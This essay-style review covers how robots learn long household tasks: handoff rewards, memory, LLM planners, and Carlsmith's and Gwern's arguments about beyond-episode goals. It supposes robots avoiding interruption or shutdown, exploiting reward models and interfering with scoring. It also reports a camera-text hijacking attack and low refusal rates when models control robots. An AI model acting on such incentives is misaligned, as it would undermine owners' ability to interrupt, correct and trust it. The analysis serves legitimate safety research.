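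People still made most of the decisions about what the robot should learn. They watched the VLA fail, chose the weak steps, wrote the contracts and supplied a few demonstrations of each step. AI coding agents then wrote the programs that switch corrections on, judge success and reset the scene, and people reviewed those programs' decisions. During practice, nobody corrected the robot's movements or told it when to switch, whereas Xu and colleagues needed a person to hand over control in every episode. People did check the earbud labels, because a seated earbud looks much like one resting on the case. They also pulled seated earbuds out and retrieved any that fell on the floor. An operator chose which trained version to continue with.

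Su and colleagues hope that AI agents will eventually find the weak steps and generate the rewards themselves. The steps could stay as short as they are now, but a contract limits a robot to what its owner wants only as far as the contract's writer understands those wants. At present the writer is a person who can read the success test and object to it.

### The handoff state

Su and colleagues found that a later failure often originated in the handoff state, the state in which one step ends and the next begins. For example, a robot might pick up an earbud successfully but hold it at an angle that makes insertion difficult. Practicing only the insertion would not correct the way the robot picks up the earbud.

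Their solution is to make the success test also check that the robot is ready for the next step. Preparing the charging case counts as a success only if the lid is open and the robot holds the case in an orientation suited to insertion. The reward is still a simple yes or no given before the insertion starts, because the person who wrote the test has already worked out what the insertion requires.

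Practicing a step on its own can also make handoffs look easier than they are. To save time, the researchers started the earbud insertions from a prepared case, so the robot saw nearly the same arrangement each time. In the full job, the positions of the case and gripper vary more, so corrections learned in practice could fail. The researchers therefore periodically trained new networks on every stored success and a sample of the failures, then used them to collect more practice. Without this stage, success rates fell on individual steps and on the whole job.

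So the multiplication of success rates comes with a condition. For three steps, the exact rule is

$$P(\text{all succeed})=P(1)\,P(2\mid1)\,P(3\mid1,2),$$

where each probability after the first describes success from the states that the earlier steps really produce. A success rate measured from a carefully prepared start may be much higher.

### Rewarding a good handoff

*Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. A simulated robot arm has to take a wrench from a holder, fit it onto a nut, and turn the nut by at least 60 degrees without the wrench coming off. The clearance is less than 2 mm. The three steps last up to 8, 10 and 10 seconds.

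As in PARTS, a frozen VLA proposes movements and small trained networks correct them. In the ordinary version, each network earns a reward for completing its own step. In the new version, the reward for a completed step is multiplied by the predicted chance that the next step will succeed:

$$r=\beta_k(s)\,p_{k+1}(o).$$

Here $\beta_k(s)$ is 1 if step $k$ has succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $p_{k+1}(o)$ is the prediction from the camera images $o$.

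Suppose two grasps both hold the wrench securely enough to pass the test, but the first gives the next step a 0.9 chance of success and the second gives it 0.4. The ordinary reward is 1 for both grasps, while the new reward is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

The difference matters most when the better grasp is harder to achieve. If the robot manages it 80% of the time and the poorer grasp 98% of the time, the ordinary reward favors the poorer grasp. But the chance of completing both steps is $0.80\times0.9=72\%$ with the better grasp and $0.98\times0.4\approx39\%$ with the poorer one. The new reward favors the better grasp even if the robot manages it only 44% of the time. Training with the new reward can therefore make the robot fail the first step's own test more often in order to raise its chance of completing both steps.

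The predictions require training the steps in reverse order. The researchers first trained the turning step with an ordinary reward, since nothing follows it. They then collected 2,560 states in which the VLA had fitted the wrench, and ran the turning step five times from each. They trained a network to predict the success rates from images, and used its predictions as the reward for training the fitting step. Finally, they repeated the procedure for the grasp, using the trained fitting step to label the examples.

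The table compares the three stages of development. The rates for fitting and turning come from starting states that an expert program prepared.

| Corrections to the VLA | Grasp | Fit | Turn | Product of the three | Whole job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.1% | 45.7% | 93.4% | 37% | 41.4% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward | 98.4% | 92.2% | 99.2% | 90% | 54.5% |
| Trained with the next step's predicted success | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 87% | 85.6% |

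Before any reinforcement learning, multiplying the subtasks' success rates roughly predicts how often the robot completes the whole job. After training with ordinary rewards, each subtask has a high success rate in isolation, but the robot completes only 54.5% of whole jobs, compared with a predicted 90%. A single VLA trained on the whole job does about as well, at 54.9%. The new reward leaves the separate success rates about the same but almost closes the gap between predicted and actual completion of the whole job.

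Most of the improvement came from the grasp. The robot completed the first two steps together in 55.5% of attempts with ordinary rewards and in 87.3% with the new ones. Liu and colleagues' predictor gave the VLA's original grasps an average score of 0.64. Ordinary training lowered this to 0.32, and the new reward raised it to 0.73. The rise to 0.73 means little by itself, because the new reward trained the policy to raise that score. The drop to 0.32 is more informative, because ordinary training never used the predictor. Although ordinary training made the robot better at passing the grasp test, it also made the robot's grasps less suitable for fitting the wrench to the nut.

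The evidence comes from one simulated job whose steps the researchers already knew. A real robot would need many physical trials to label the handoff states, though the finished policies would run without the predictor. Like RECAP's policies, the grasping policy doesn't compare possible futures when it runs.

As with the hopping robot, a prediction adds influence that Carlsmith's incentivized episode doesn't include. The robot never goes on to fit the wrench while it is learning the grasp, so the next step's influence comes from other attempts that ended in similar states.

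### Older answers to the same problem

Researchers had worked out much of the theory before robots could use it on camera images. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (1999), divided the value of starting a subtask into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a)=V(a,s)+C(i,s,a).$$

In MAXQ, $V(a,s)$ is the reward expected during subtask $a$ when it starts in state $s$. The completion function $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward expected afterwards, until the larger task $i$ is finished. MAXQ uses the completion function when choosing among subtasks, but each subtask still has its own local objective, which need not include what happens after the subtask ends.

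Dietterich illustrates the drawback using a robot that leaves a room through one of two doors to reach a goal. The robot loses a point for every move. The goal is 2 moves beyond the upper door and 6 beyond the lower. A robot 3 moves from the upper door and 1 from the lower should use the upper door, for a total of 5 moves instead of 7. But if its subtask is only to leave the room, it will use the lower door, which is closer. The programmer can correct this by assigning the upper door a value of −2 and the lower door −6, but has to know or guess those values. Liu and colleagues' predictor supplies the equivalent values for grasps.

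Training a subtask without regard to later steps also has an advantage, because the programmer can reuse it in other tasks. But a grasp trained specifically to help fit a wrench onto a nut may be a poor way to hand the wrench to a person.

In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (2006), Marthi, Russell and Andre explain that leaving out the value of a subtask's exit state risks poor decisions, while including it means learning about everything that might happen afterwards. They point out that this problem disappears when a subtask can end in only one way. A taxi driving to a fixed address will be at that address when it arrives, so the value of being there can't affect the choice of route. If the taxi also has a fuel tank, different routes leave it with different amounts of fuel, so the value of the exit state can affect the choice again.

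The same reasoning applies to robots. If a success test specified every detail of the handoff that affects the next step, all successful grasps would have the same future value, and multiplying by that value would change nothing. A learned prediction of future value can add information only when grasps that pass the test still differ in ways that affect the next step.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each subtask the original task's reward plus a value for the state in which the subtask stops. They distinguish stopping, which leaves the world as it is, from termination, which resets it and ends any further value. They also warn against setting the stopping value to the full estimate of future reward, because the subtask would then approximate the main task and solving it separately would probably add nothing.

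### A written test or a learned value

PARTS and Foresight Residual RL both use short practice attempts and limited corrections, but they differ in the goal they train each step to meet. With a written readiness test, a developer can read the step's whole goal, for example that the lid is open and the case faces the right way. If the robot does something unwelcome to pass the test, the developer can compare the behavior with the test and revise the test. The test also treats all passing states alike, so training doesn't reward the robot for improving the handoff beyond what it needs to pass.

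Its weakness is that people have to notice what matters. Nobody had specified a wrench angle that would hold when the wrench touched the nut, and the ordinary grasp test missed the problem. A learned value can pick up such details from results, but a developer can't tell from a predicted value of 0.9 whether it reflects the angle of the wrench, the position of the fingers or some accident of the simulation. The grasp predictor correctly classified 86.2% of outcomes on held-out examples, compared with 73.9% for always guessing success. That is accurate enough to improve training, but it leaves errors for a policy to exploit, as the drawer-opening policy exploited its reward model. Liu and colleagues keep the corrections small partly so that the robot stays close to states in the predictor's training data.

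The written test limits agency better because it confines what the robot learns to a result that someone chose, including any preparation that person thought worthwhile. The learned value rewards anything the robot can do in the earlier step that makes later success more likely. In the wrench job, this produces a better grip. In a job where a person might interrupt the next step, it could also favor actions that make interruption less likely, provided the examples used to train the predictor included interruptions.

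Liu and colleagues limit this effect by predicting only one step ahead. They reward a grasp for helping the robot fit the wrench, whether or not the nut then turns. They note that the prediction could extend through all the remaining steps. The grasp's reward would then equal the chance of completing the job from that point, as in the extreme case Sutton and colleagues warn about. The robot would be trained to complete the whole job even though practice still lasted eight seconds.

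Some developers improve handoffs without changing the reward. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* keeps a separate success reward for each specialist and trains a selector to decide which one should act. On the real robot, this completed 23 of 35 connector jobs, compared with 3 for the VLA alone. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) uses a separately trained evaluator to decide when to move to the next subtask. In *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026), a language-model agent keeps written notes on how to carry out a step so that the next one can follow. In these methods, the trained skill keeps a local goal and the selector or agent accounts for later steps, which may make it easier for developers to inspect how the system does so.

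Later steps can also influence a skill by means other than its reward. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* trained each specialist on a local reward, but in simulation it chose which trained version to keep by success on the whole job. This selection favored versions that worked well with the steps that followed.

### What would make the chain open-ended

Neither method rewards the robot for what it does after the job ends. PARTS stops counting rewards when each contract ends, and in Foresight Residual RL the final step has no later step whose success can be predicted. For example, once the nut has turned far enough, the robot gets no reward for putting the wrench back in its holder.

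Adding more steps to a job would not remove this boundary. In a hundred-step job with predictions that extend to the end, training would reward the first step for helping the other 99, but not for helping the next job. A three-step job could lose the boundary if training rewarded its last step for making the first step of another job easier. Training would then reward putting the wrench back, because the next grasp would be more likely to succeed.

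In an example from Marthi and colleagues, a taxi's program serves one passenger after another until the episode ends, so the value of finishing a subtask includes the fares from all future passengers. A taxi trained without that value was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places, where it would be poorly positioned for the next fare. Including the value improves the taxi's decisions by making it account for the whole episode on each trip.

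Future jobs can easily outweigh the present one. Suppose each job earns 1 for success, the robot succeeds 80% of the time, and each later job counts for 90% as much as the one before. The total expected reward $W$ satisfies

$$W=0.8+0.9W,$$

so $W$ is 8. The present job contributes 0.8 and all later jobs together contribute 7.2. Training on this total would favor abandoning the present job if doing so reliably prevented the loss of the later ones. As with tidying the tools between shelves, the same incentive would cover less welcome preparation, such as avoiding a shutdown or keeping hold of a shared tool.

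A developer could make a skill's training depend on the results of later subtasks by training it on the next subtask's predicted success, by letting value estimates continue past the end of a subtask, or by selecting policies for their output over many subtasks. A planner that keeps assigning new subtasks doesn't create this dependence, as long as each skill is trained only on the result of its own subtask.

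A chain can also run indefinitely even though every subtask is of limited length. In Dietterich's two-room example, suppose the second subtask counts as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room. The first subtask then sends it out again, and the cycle repeats. Neither subtask includes a goal beyond its own room. Dietterich fixes the problem by counting the second subtask as successful only when the robot reaches the goal.

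## Longer household tasks: longer episodes, memory and planners

Cleaning a kitchen varies more than the wrench job, which has the same three steps every time. The number of dirty plates and the food left on the counter change from day to day, and the whole job can take fifteen minutes or more. To train a robot for this, developers can reward one long attempt at the whole job, give the policy a memory so that its next movement can depend on something it did ten minutes earlier, or keep the motor skills short and have a planner call them one after another.

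Many robots combine longer episodes, memory and planners, but each affects agency differently. Rewarding a longer attempt can let later consequences of an action shape the policy. A memory lets the policy use more of its past, regardless of what the training rewards. A planner takes over the decisions about the job, and it learned to make decisions in separate training.

### Rewarding one long attempt

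RECAP's ten-minute limit for assembling a box is long for robot training. A round of 600 attempts at a 15-minute job would take up to 150 hours of robot time, compared with a little over three hours if each attempt lasted 20 seconds. Each long attempt would still produce only one label, and that label wouldn't show which of the job's many skills had failed.

A longer episode doesn't necessarily lengthen the effective horizon of training, which also depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 decisions a second, the horizon is 10 seconds however long the episode lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9999 at the same decision rate, a reward at the end of a 15-minute attempt would count for 41% of its value at the start of the attempt. Without discounting, as in RECAP, it would count for its full value.

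Simulation eliminates most of the robot time that training would otherwise take, and it allows exact resets. In *Behavior-Skill*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided 10,000 recorded demonstrations of 50 simulated household tasks into 235,492 skills, averaging 16.6 seconds each. They saved the complete state of the simulated house just before each skill began. The original recordings sometimes left out objects at rest, so the researchers had to replay each demonstration from the start to recover them. A policy can now attempt one skill from the middle of a long task, and the simulator can restore the same saved state for the next attempt.

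Ma and colleagues use the saved states to test policies. For reinforcement learning, the same technique would let developers choose the length of an episode and the kind of reset separately:

| | Simulator restores the scene | Scene carries over |
|---|---|---|
| One 17-second skill | Rewards cover the skill, and the next attempt starts fresh | Rewards cover the skill, but it changes how the next attempt starts |
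| One 15-minute job | Rewards cover the whole job, and the next job starts fresh | Rewards cover the whole job, and it changes how the next job starts |

If an episode lasts 15 minutes and the scene is restored afterward, training can favor laying out tools in minute two because they save time in minute twelve, but the robot gains nothing by laying them out for tomorrow. The robot that tidies its tools between shelves has 17-second episodes and no reset. In a real home, long jobs and missing resets usually occur together, so experience there would not show which of them had changed the robot's behavior.

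### Remembering what has been done

Physical Intelligence wants robots that can "do a job", such as cooking a meal, and thinks that how a robot combines its skills is a growing bottleneck. One obstacle is that most VLAs act only on their current camera images. If someone hides an object in one of four drawers, a robot without memory has to guess which drawer to open and is right about a quarter of the time.

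Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, describe the company's solution, which divides the work between a high-level and a low-level policy:

$$\pi_{\text{HL}}(l_{t+1},m_{t+1}\mid o_t,m_t,g),\qquad \pi_{\text{LL}}(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-K:t},l_{t+1},g).$$

The high-level policy receives the job instruction $g$, the current observation $o_t$ and a short written summary $m_t$ of what has happened so far. It produces the next subtask $l_{t+1}$ and an updated summary. For example, after the robot puts away a plate and picks up a bowl, the policy adds the bowl to the summary. The low-level policy turns the subtask and the last few seconds of video into movements $a$. In some experiments the video memory covered the last 54 seconds, while the written summary covered jobs of up to 15 minutes.

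To create training data for the summaries, the researchers gave a language model the list of subtasks from each recorded job, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to keep only what still mattered. The high-level policy learned to produce similar summaries. In the rest of its training, the robot learned to imitate human demonstrations, recordings of earlier policies and human corrections. The training Torne and colleagues describe includes no reward for a clean kitchen.

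The tests had the robot collect ingredients and cookware for recipes in unfamiliar kitchens, and clean a kitchen, which included washing dishes with soap and running water. The robot needed both the video and the summary. Without the video, it could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate and continue indefinitely. Memory therefore made this robot more bounded in one respect, by helping it recognize when to stop.

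Memory also made the robot more goal-directed within the job. When the robot failed to pick up a chopstick from a table of unfamiliar height, or pulled a fridge door from the wrong side, a person demonstrated the correction. By imitating these corrections, a policy that could remember the failed attempt learned to try something else. A policy without memory, trained on the same corrections, tended to repeat its mistake.

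A person can read the written summary, which should make the robot easier to supervise. But the summary is a poor record of events, because the researchers trained the policy to leave out what no longer matters, including failed attempts. When they tried keeping every past subtask instruction instead, the robot did much worse, since a struggling robot repeats the same instruction many times and human demonstrators rarely do.

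*MOST* (2026) describes a policy with no separate planner. During training, its memory learns to predict the subtask and the state of each relevant object, both now and a little later. On three simulated household tasks, whose demonstrations averaged 3.8 minutes, the policy completed 6.7% of attempts, while the same base model without memory completed none. Average progress through the task rose from 21% to 42%. Predicting the next stage is a kind of foresight, but the policy learns it from what demonstrators did next and doesn't use it to compare outcomes.

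Researchers also describe much shorter tasks as long. *Memory before Goal* (2026) describes a test for humanoid robots with "extended" episodes that average 23 seconds. The robot has to remember a brief visual cue for roughly 13 to 23 seconds.

The robot uses all these memories for its current job. Torne and colleagues leave memory that lasts for weeks, months or years to future work. Such a memory would weaken the reset, because restoring a kitchen does not erase what the robot has stored about it. Shah's doubts about Drexler's account concerned agents with this kind of memory. But long-term memory doesn't by itself give a robot any reason to prepare for later jobs. If developers also rewarded the robot for its results over many jobs, writing useful notes would increase its reward, just as tidying the tools would.

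### General models as planners

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, is a VLA that can control a humanoid robot's whole body. Its planner is a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), ER 2 takes the user's instructions, monitors the room, works out the steps, calls the VLA to carry them out and tracks progress until the task is done. ER 2 can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, change the plan when a step fails, and coordinate different kinds of robots.

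*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses no VLA at all. It connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid through a library of skills, including walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. It added no policy learning and no training data from the test kitchen. Astra first guided the robot around the room, choosing where to look, and then built a simulated copy of the kitchen from the recordings.

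The robot keeps this spatial memory for later tasks. When a person asked for forgotten medicine, the robot used stored images to find the right drawer, took the medicine out and handed it over. In another task, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. According to *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the cleanup took a long time and the medicine video is heavily sped up.

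*MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner in more detail. The planner, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, receives the goal, the current camera images, a log of earlier steps and a list of skills, and returns one next step, such as picking up a red can. A small network trained for that skill produces the movements. GPT-5.4 also serves as a critic, examining recent images to judge whether the step is complete, is incomplete or has gone wrong. An ordinary program then moves on, retries the step or requests a new plan.

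The planner and critic account for much of the system's persistence. MobiAgent completed 65% of attempts at four simulated household tasks, compared with 42.5% for the winning entry in a 2025 competition. When it could retry a failed step but not change the plan, success fell to 40%. Without the critic, it fell to 10%. These figures are rough because there were only ten attempts per task, but a drop from 65% to 10% is too large to be chance. If a can lands beside the bin, the motor skill for placing objects cannot recover, but the critic detects the miss and the planner sends the robot to pick up the can again.

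Successful runs took from about 3 minutes (turning on a radio) to 26 minutes (fetching two bottles of beer). Calls to GPT-5.4 took up about half of that time.

### MobiAgent's self-improvement loop

MobiAgent also improves its motor skills from its own experience. After a round of work, one AI model cuts the recordings into clips of single skills and describes each clip. A second model checks that the descriptions form a sensible sequence, without watching the video. The skill networks then learn to imitate the accepted clips. On a real robot, two updates, each using about 20 successful runs per task, raised the success rate from 32.5% to 57.5%. In a simulated test with more rounds, success rose from 18.75% to 27.5% by the third round and then leveled off.

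The title of *MobiAgent* calls this recursive self-improvement, but only the motor skills change. GPT-5.4 stays as it is.

Outcomes influence what the robot learns in this loop, even though there is no explicit reward. On the real robot, clips come from runs where the whole job succeeded, so a way of picking up a can that more often leads to a finished job supplies more of the training data. Events minutes later can therefore shape a skill that lasts a few seconds, much as a learned handoff value would.

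Liu and colleagues describe a failure in which the robot picks up a can but ends with its arm turned away from the bin, so it can't place the can. The critic accepts the pickup because it evaluates only that step. Selecting for whole jobs would tend to remove such pickups, but it wouldn't favor preparing for the next job, because the researchers reset the scene between their trials.

### Task length and rewarded length

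The table shows how long each robot works and how much of that time its reported reinforcement learning covers. It leaves out the earlier training of general models such as Astra and GPT-5.4.

| System | Task length | Length of rewarded unit | Parts trained by reinforcement learning | What persists between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues' $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) | Limits of 200 to 600 seconds | Whole attempt | VLA | The scene, during long runs |
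| Xu and colleagues' charger robot (2026) | 30 to 120 seconds | 5 to 20 seconds | Small networks added to a frozen VLA | Nothing in controlled tests |
| Su and colleagues' PARTS (2026) | 20 to 120 seconds | 3 to 15 seconds | Small networks added to a frozen VLA | Nothing during practice, apart from the updated networks |
| Torne and colleagues' MEM (2026) | Up to 15 minutes | No reward described | None described | Memory covers only the current job |
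| *MOST* (2026) | Demonstrations average 3.8 minutes | None; learns from demonstrations | None described | Memory covers only the current job |
| Gemini Robotics 2 with ER 2 (2026) | Several minutes | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| Huh and colleagues' HomeBody (2026) | Repeated trips across a kitchen | No policy learning added | None added | Stored images and a simulated copy of the room |
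| Liu and colleagues' MobiAgent (2026) | About 3 to 26 minutes in simulation | None; imitates successful runs | None described for the motor skills | Updated motor skills |

The longest rewarded unit in the table is ten minutes. The robots that work for longer use memory or a planner, and their developers report no reinforcement learning on the whole job. The worry is that household work will lead developers to lengthen the rewarded episode. They could do so, but these systems show little sign of it yet. Physical Intelligence has a memory system and the charger robot's training method, which it could combine for this purpose, but it published them as separate projects within three weeks of each other in March 2026.

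### Where a planner's tendencies come from

The earlier argument about short episodes may hold as well for a household robot's motor skills as it does for the charger policy. But it does not apply to the model that chooses which skill to use, because that model didn't learn in those episodes.

The planner's tendencies come from its own training. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and trained on that model's data plus additional material about physical tasks. It complies with the company's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash. HomeBody uses Astra unchanged. If such a model has learned elsewhere to pursue goals persistently or look for ways around obstacles, it can do the same with a robot, however short the robot's training episodes were.

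In some experiments, a general model controls the movements too. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The result was impressive after five tries.

However, a model's tendencies don't always carry over intact from one setting to another. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, reports on a simulated test of seven leading models. The models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions given as ordinary text requests, but only 25% when they had to write a program to control the robot, and 18% to 19% when they commanded the arm's position or joint angles directly. The test measured obedience to harmful instructions, so it provides little evidence about whether models have aims of their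 own. But it does show that good conduct in a chat window is weak evidence of good conduct with a robot. For the same reason, a fault observed in office work might not appear when the model controls a robot in a kitchen.

### The planner as a bounded service

Someone who shares Drexler's view can reply that a planner may also be a bounded service. Planning a kitchen cleanup is a job with an end, like translating a document, if the planner has a stated task, a stopping condition and a person who approves its plans.

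MobiAgent fits this description fairly well. Each run has a written goal, and the planner's instructions prohibit adding unrelated actions. An ordinary program limits how often the robot can retry a step and allows at most three new plans. The program also controls when the task ends, so the planner can't extend the run by deciding that more work would be useful. But the program relies on the critic to judge what is complete. The critic sometimes accepts a step too early, and because it is the same model as the planner, the two may miss the same mistakes.

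The other systems are harder to assess. HomeBody's cleanup has a recognizable end, when the coffee bags are on the island and the spoiled cartons are gone. Its exploration phase began with the request "please explore the space!", which specifies neither a result nor a time limit. ER 2 tracks a job until it is finished, but Parada doesn't mention a limit on time or attempts.

Human approval is the weakest part of the reply. Google DeepMind has introduced a test of whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks and asks for help when uncertain. A planner that asks for help when uncertain is still the one deciding when to involve a person. In MobiAgent's trials on a real robot, operators stepped in only to prevent serious physical safety violations. Neither arrangement requires anyone to approve a plan before the robot starts.

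Training limits what the charger policy can do and what it has had reason to learn. Even a planner that met all three conditions would instead be limited by its instructions and the program around it, which its owner can change without retraining anything. Raising MobiAgent's limit from three new plans to thirty might take one line of code. The services reply is right that people can use a general planner for bounded jobs, but the planner's behavior on a looser job would depend on training that household robot developers mostly did not do.

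### Gwern's argument for autonomy

The writer Gwern argues that people will want looser limits. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, online since at least 2017, responds to the proposal that AI systems should only give answers and leave actions to people. Gwern's economic objection is that customers want results. Drivers, for example, want directions only as a means of arriving. Similarly, few people would pay for a robot that only listed cleaning steps, even if the list were excellent.

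Waiting for human approval also slows a system down, and the delay matters more as the rest of the system improves. Suppose a kitchen job consists of 50 skills averaging 16.6 seconds, and a person spends 10 seconds approving each one. The robot works for 830 seconds and waits for 500, so approval takes up 38% of the time. If the robot becomes twice as fast, approval takes up 55%. Even if the robot's work took no time, the approvals would take more than eight minutes, and a person would have to be present throughout.

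Gwern's other objection is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose what to look at, what to compute and which data to learn from. In a small example from HomeBody, Astra chose the viewpoints from which it later reconstructed the kitchen. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving answers, so with enough experience to learn when not to act, it should perform at least as well as a tool.

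That last step accounts for performance but not for the cost of mistakes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents. Most of a model's intelligence may also come from learning to predict text and images, with action adding relatively little. The robots here fit this possibility, since their planners had most of their ability before they controlled a robot. But a system that gained most of its intelligence as a tool can still act as an agent once someone connects it to a body.

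The argument is stronger against some of the planner's limits than others. Approving every step is slow, but approving one plan at the start would add only 10 seconds to the kitchen job. A time limit doesn't affect runs that finish before it. Developers still have some reason to loosen it, because many failed attempts might succeed with more time, and MobiAgent did much better when it could make new plans. The stated task may come under more pressure than either the single approval or the time limit, because many owners would rather give the robot an endless job like "keep the kitchen clean" than a bounded one like "wash these dishes".

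Drexler does not deny that people will build agents. A comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated". The commenter adds that anyone who can build reliable AI from tools could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, repeats the commercial argument for current AI companies, whose users want agents.

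Few customers have yet used household robots in ways that would test these predictions. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, reports that the San Francisco company Nori planned to assemble 100 robots in its second batch, in the fall of 2026. Sales on that scale reveal little about how much autonomy most households will want or accept.

### What mobility adds

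A robot that moves around a home can do things that nobody can undo. HomeBody decided which cartons had gone bad and threw them away. If it had thrown out the wrong one, someone could perhaps have retrieved it from the bin, but nobody could have recovered milk poured down the sink. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions an evaluation in which a leading model controlled a robot arm directly. The researchers had to halt the physical tests after unsafe actions damaged equipment that they could have reset instantly in a simulator.

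Stopping the robot doesn't always prevent harm, either. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that hazards in a home often develop as the scene changes, even when the instruction is harmless, and that the robot may need to remove the hazard and finish safely. Orseau and Armstrong's "stop moving" policy would be wrong for a robot washing dishes if freezing may leave the tap running into a blocked sink. The robot might have to turn off the tap before it stops, so it needs to keep some ability to pursue an outcome after a person has told it to stop.

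People also come closer to a household robot than to a laboratory arm. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planner halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work by itself when the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the company's feature for stopping when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the model card tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an attack that hijacks a robot by placing misleading text in view of its cameras, so a note on a fridge could act as an instruction.

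Mobility also gives a robot more ways to reach the same result. In one of its simulated tests, MobiAgent has six skills. Six skills applied to 20 objects allow 120 next steps and more than 200 million four-step plans. Most of those plans are useless, but a planner with a good model of the room can find the few that work, including some that its developers never considered. ER 2 can also call on other robots.

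These extra options affect which behavior a reward would reinforce. Suppose developers trained a mobile robot on a whole kitchen job, with RECAP's loss of one point per second, and the robot had to halt for 60 seconds whenever someone walked in. If closing the kitchen door takes 5 seconds and reliably keeps people out, it raises the expected score whenever the chance of a visit is above about 8%. A fixed arm plugging in a charger would lose the same points while it waited, but it couldn't reach the door. A general planner might decide to close the door without this training, just because its owner asked it to finish quickly.

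## Whether short training can produce long-range goals

A robot that closes the kitchen door to avoid interruptions recovers the time this takes within the same job, so a reward for finishing quickly is enough to explain its behavior. A robot that lowered today's score to make tomorrow's job easier would be harder to explain this way. It would seem to have a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the incentivized episode ends.

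Training on short episodes doesn't reward long-range goals, but a policy could still acquire one. In Carlsmith's gold coin example, a policy whose goal is to get coins over all time can score just as well in a ten-minute episode as one whose goal is to get coins only in that episode.

Long-range and single-episode goals lead to different behavior only when the policy can give up coins in this episode for more coins in a later one. Suppose it collects 10 coins a minute in a ten-minute episode but can spend one minute unlocking a chest that will hold 50 coins in the next episode. A policy that aims to maximize coins over all time unlocks the chest and ends the present episode with 90 coins instead of 100, so training weakens whatever led it to do so. If there is no chest, the long-range goal doesn't reduce the coins collected in the episode, so training doesn't select against it.

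Resets keep practice from rewarding preparation, but they may also keep a policy with a long-range goal from ever facing a choice that reveals the goal.

Carlsmith expects long-range goals mainly because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a math problem may still care whether the problem gets solved after the five minutes are up. A laundry policy might aim for a shirt that is folded when the rater looks at it, or for one that stays folded. If someone clears the table after every rating, training won't distinguish between these two goals.

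His main reason for doubt is that pursuing goals in the distant future tends to waste effort during training. If the math model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century, it would score badly. A model also doesn't need any concept of an episode to have a within-episode goal. For example, a policy whose only goal is to put a particular plug in a particular socket has nothing left to do once the plug is in.

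It's also unclear what unit of time a policy would use to limit its goal. Carlsmith points out that a model might count simulated steps or keystrokes instead of minutes, and thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely. RECAP's robots don't get a clock reading as input, so "within 200 seconds" would be an odd goal for them to learn.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a long-range goal because the goal improves the score. A model that knew it was in training might perform well so that it could pursue its own aims later. But training changes a model in small steps, each of which has to raise the reward. He compares this to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with their family into a person devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting the connections in their brain. He doubts training would create a long-range goal this way but doesn't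 rule it out. It would also require a model that understands its own training, and there is no sign that the charger policy does.

### Long episodes and long-range judgments

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways developers might train a model for long-term work. They could use long episodes, for example a month each, and base the reward on the actual results. Or they could keep episodes short and reward behavior they expect to have good results later.

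Training with month-long episodes rewards a model for anything that raises its score within the month, which could include interfering with how people score it. But no training run can penalize a model for ignoring what happens in a trillion years, so the basic argument against goals that extend beyond the episode applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks long episodes make such goals at least somewhat more likely. A model trained on long episodes will be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so it will already have much of what it needs to pursue a distant goal. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a whole year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely, but says he can't justify it.

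Carlsmith assumes throughout that the models are already goal-directed and understand their situation. Robot motor policies fall short of that, so longer episodes might matter more for them, because they could make the policies goal-directed to begin with. He mentions this effect but sets it aside.

The short-episode approach saves time, since a company that wants more profit next year can't wait a year for each reward. In a household, a rater could watch 20 seconds of tidying and score it by how usable the kitchen will probably be on Friday. The rater's foresight, rather than the length of the episode, then limits how far ahead the policy learns to plan.

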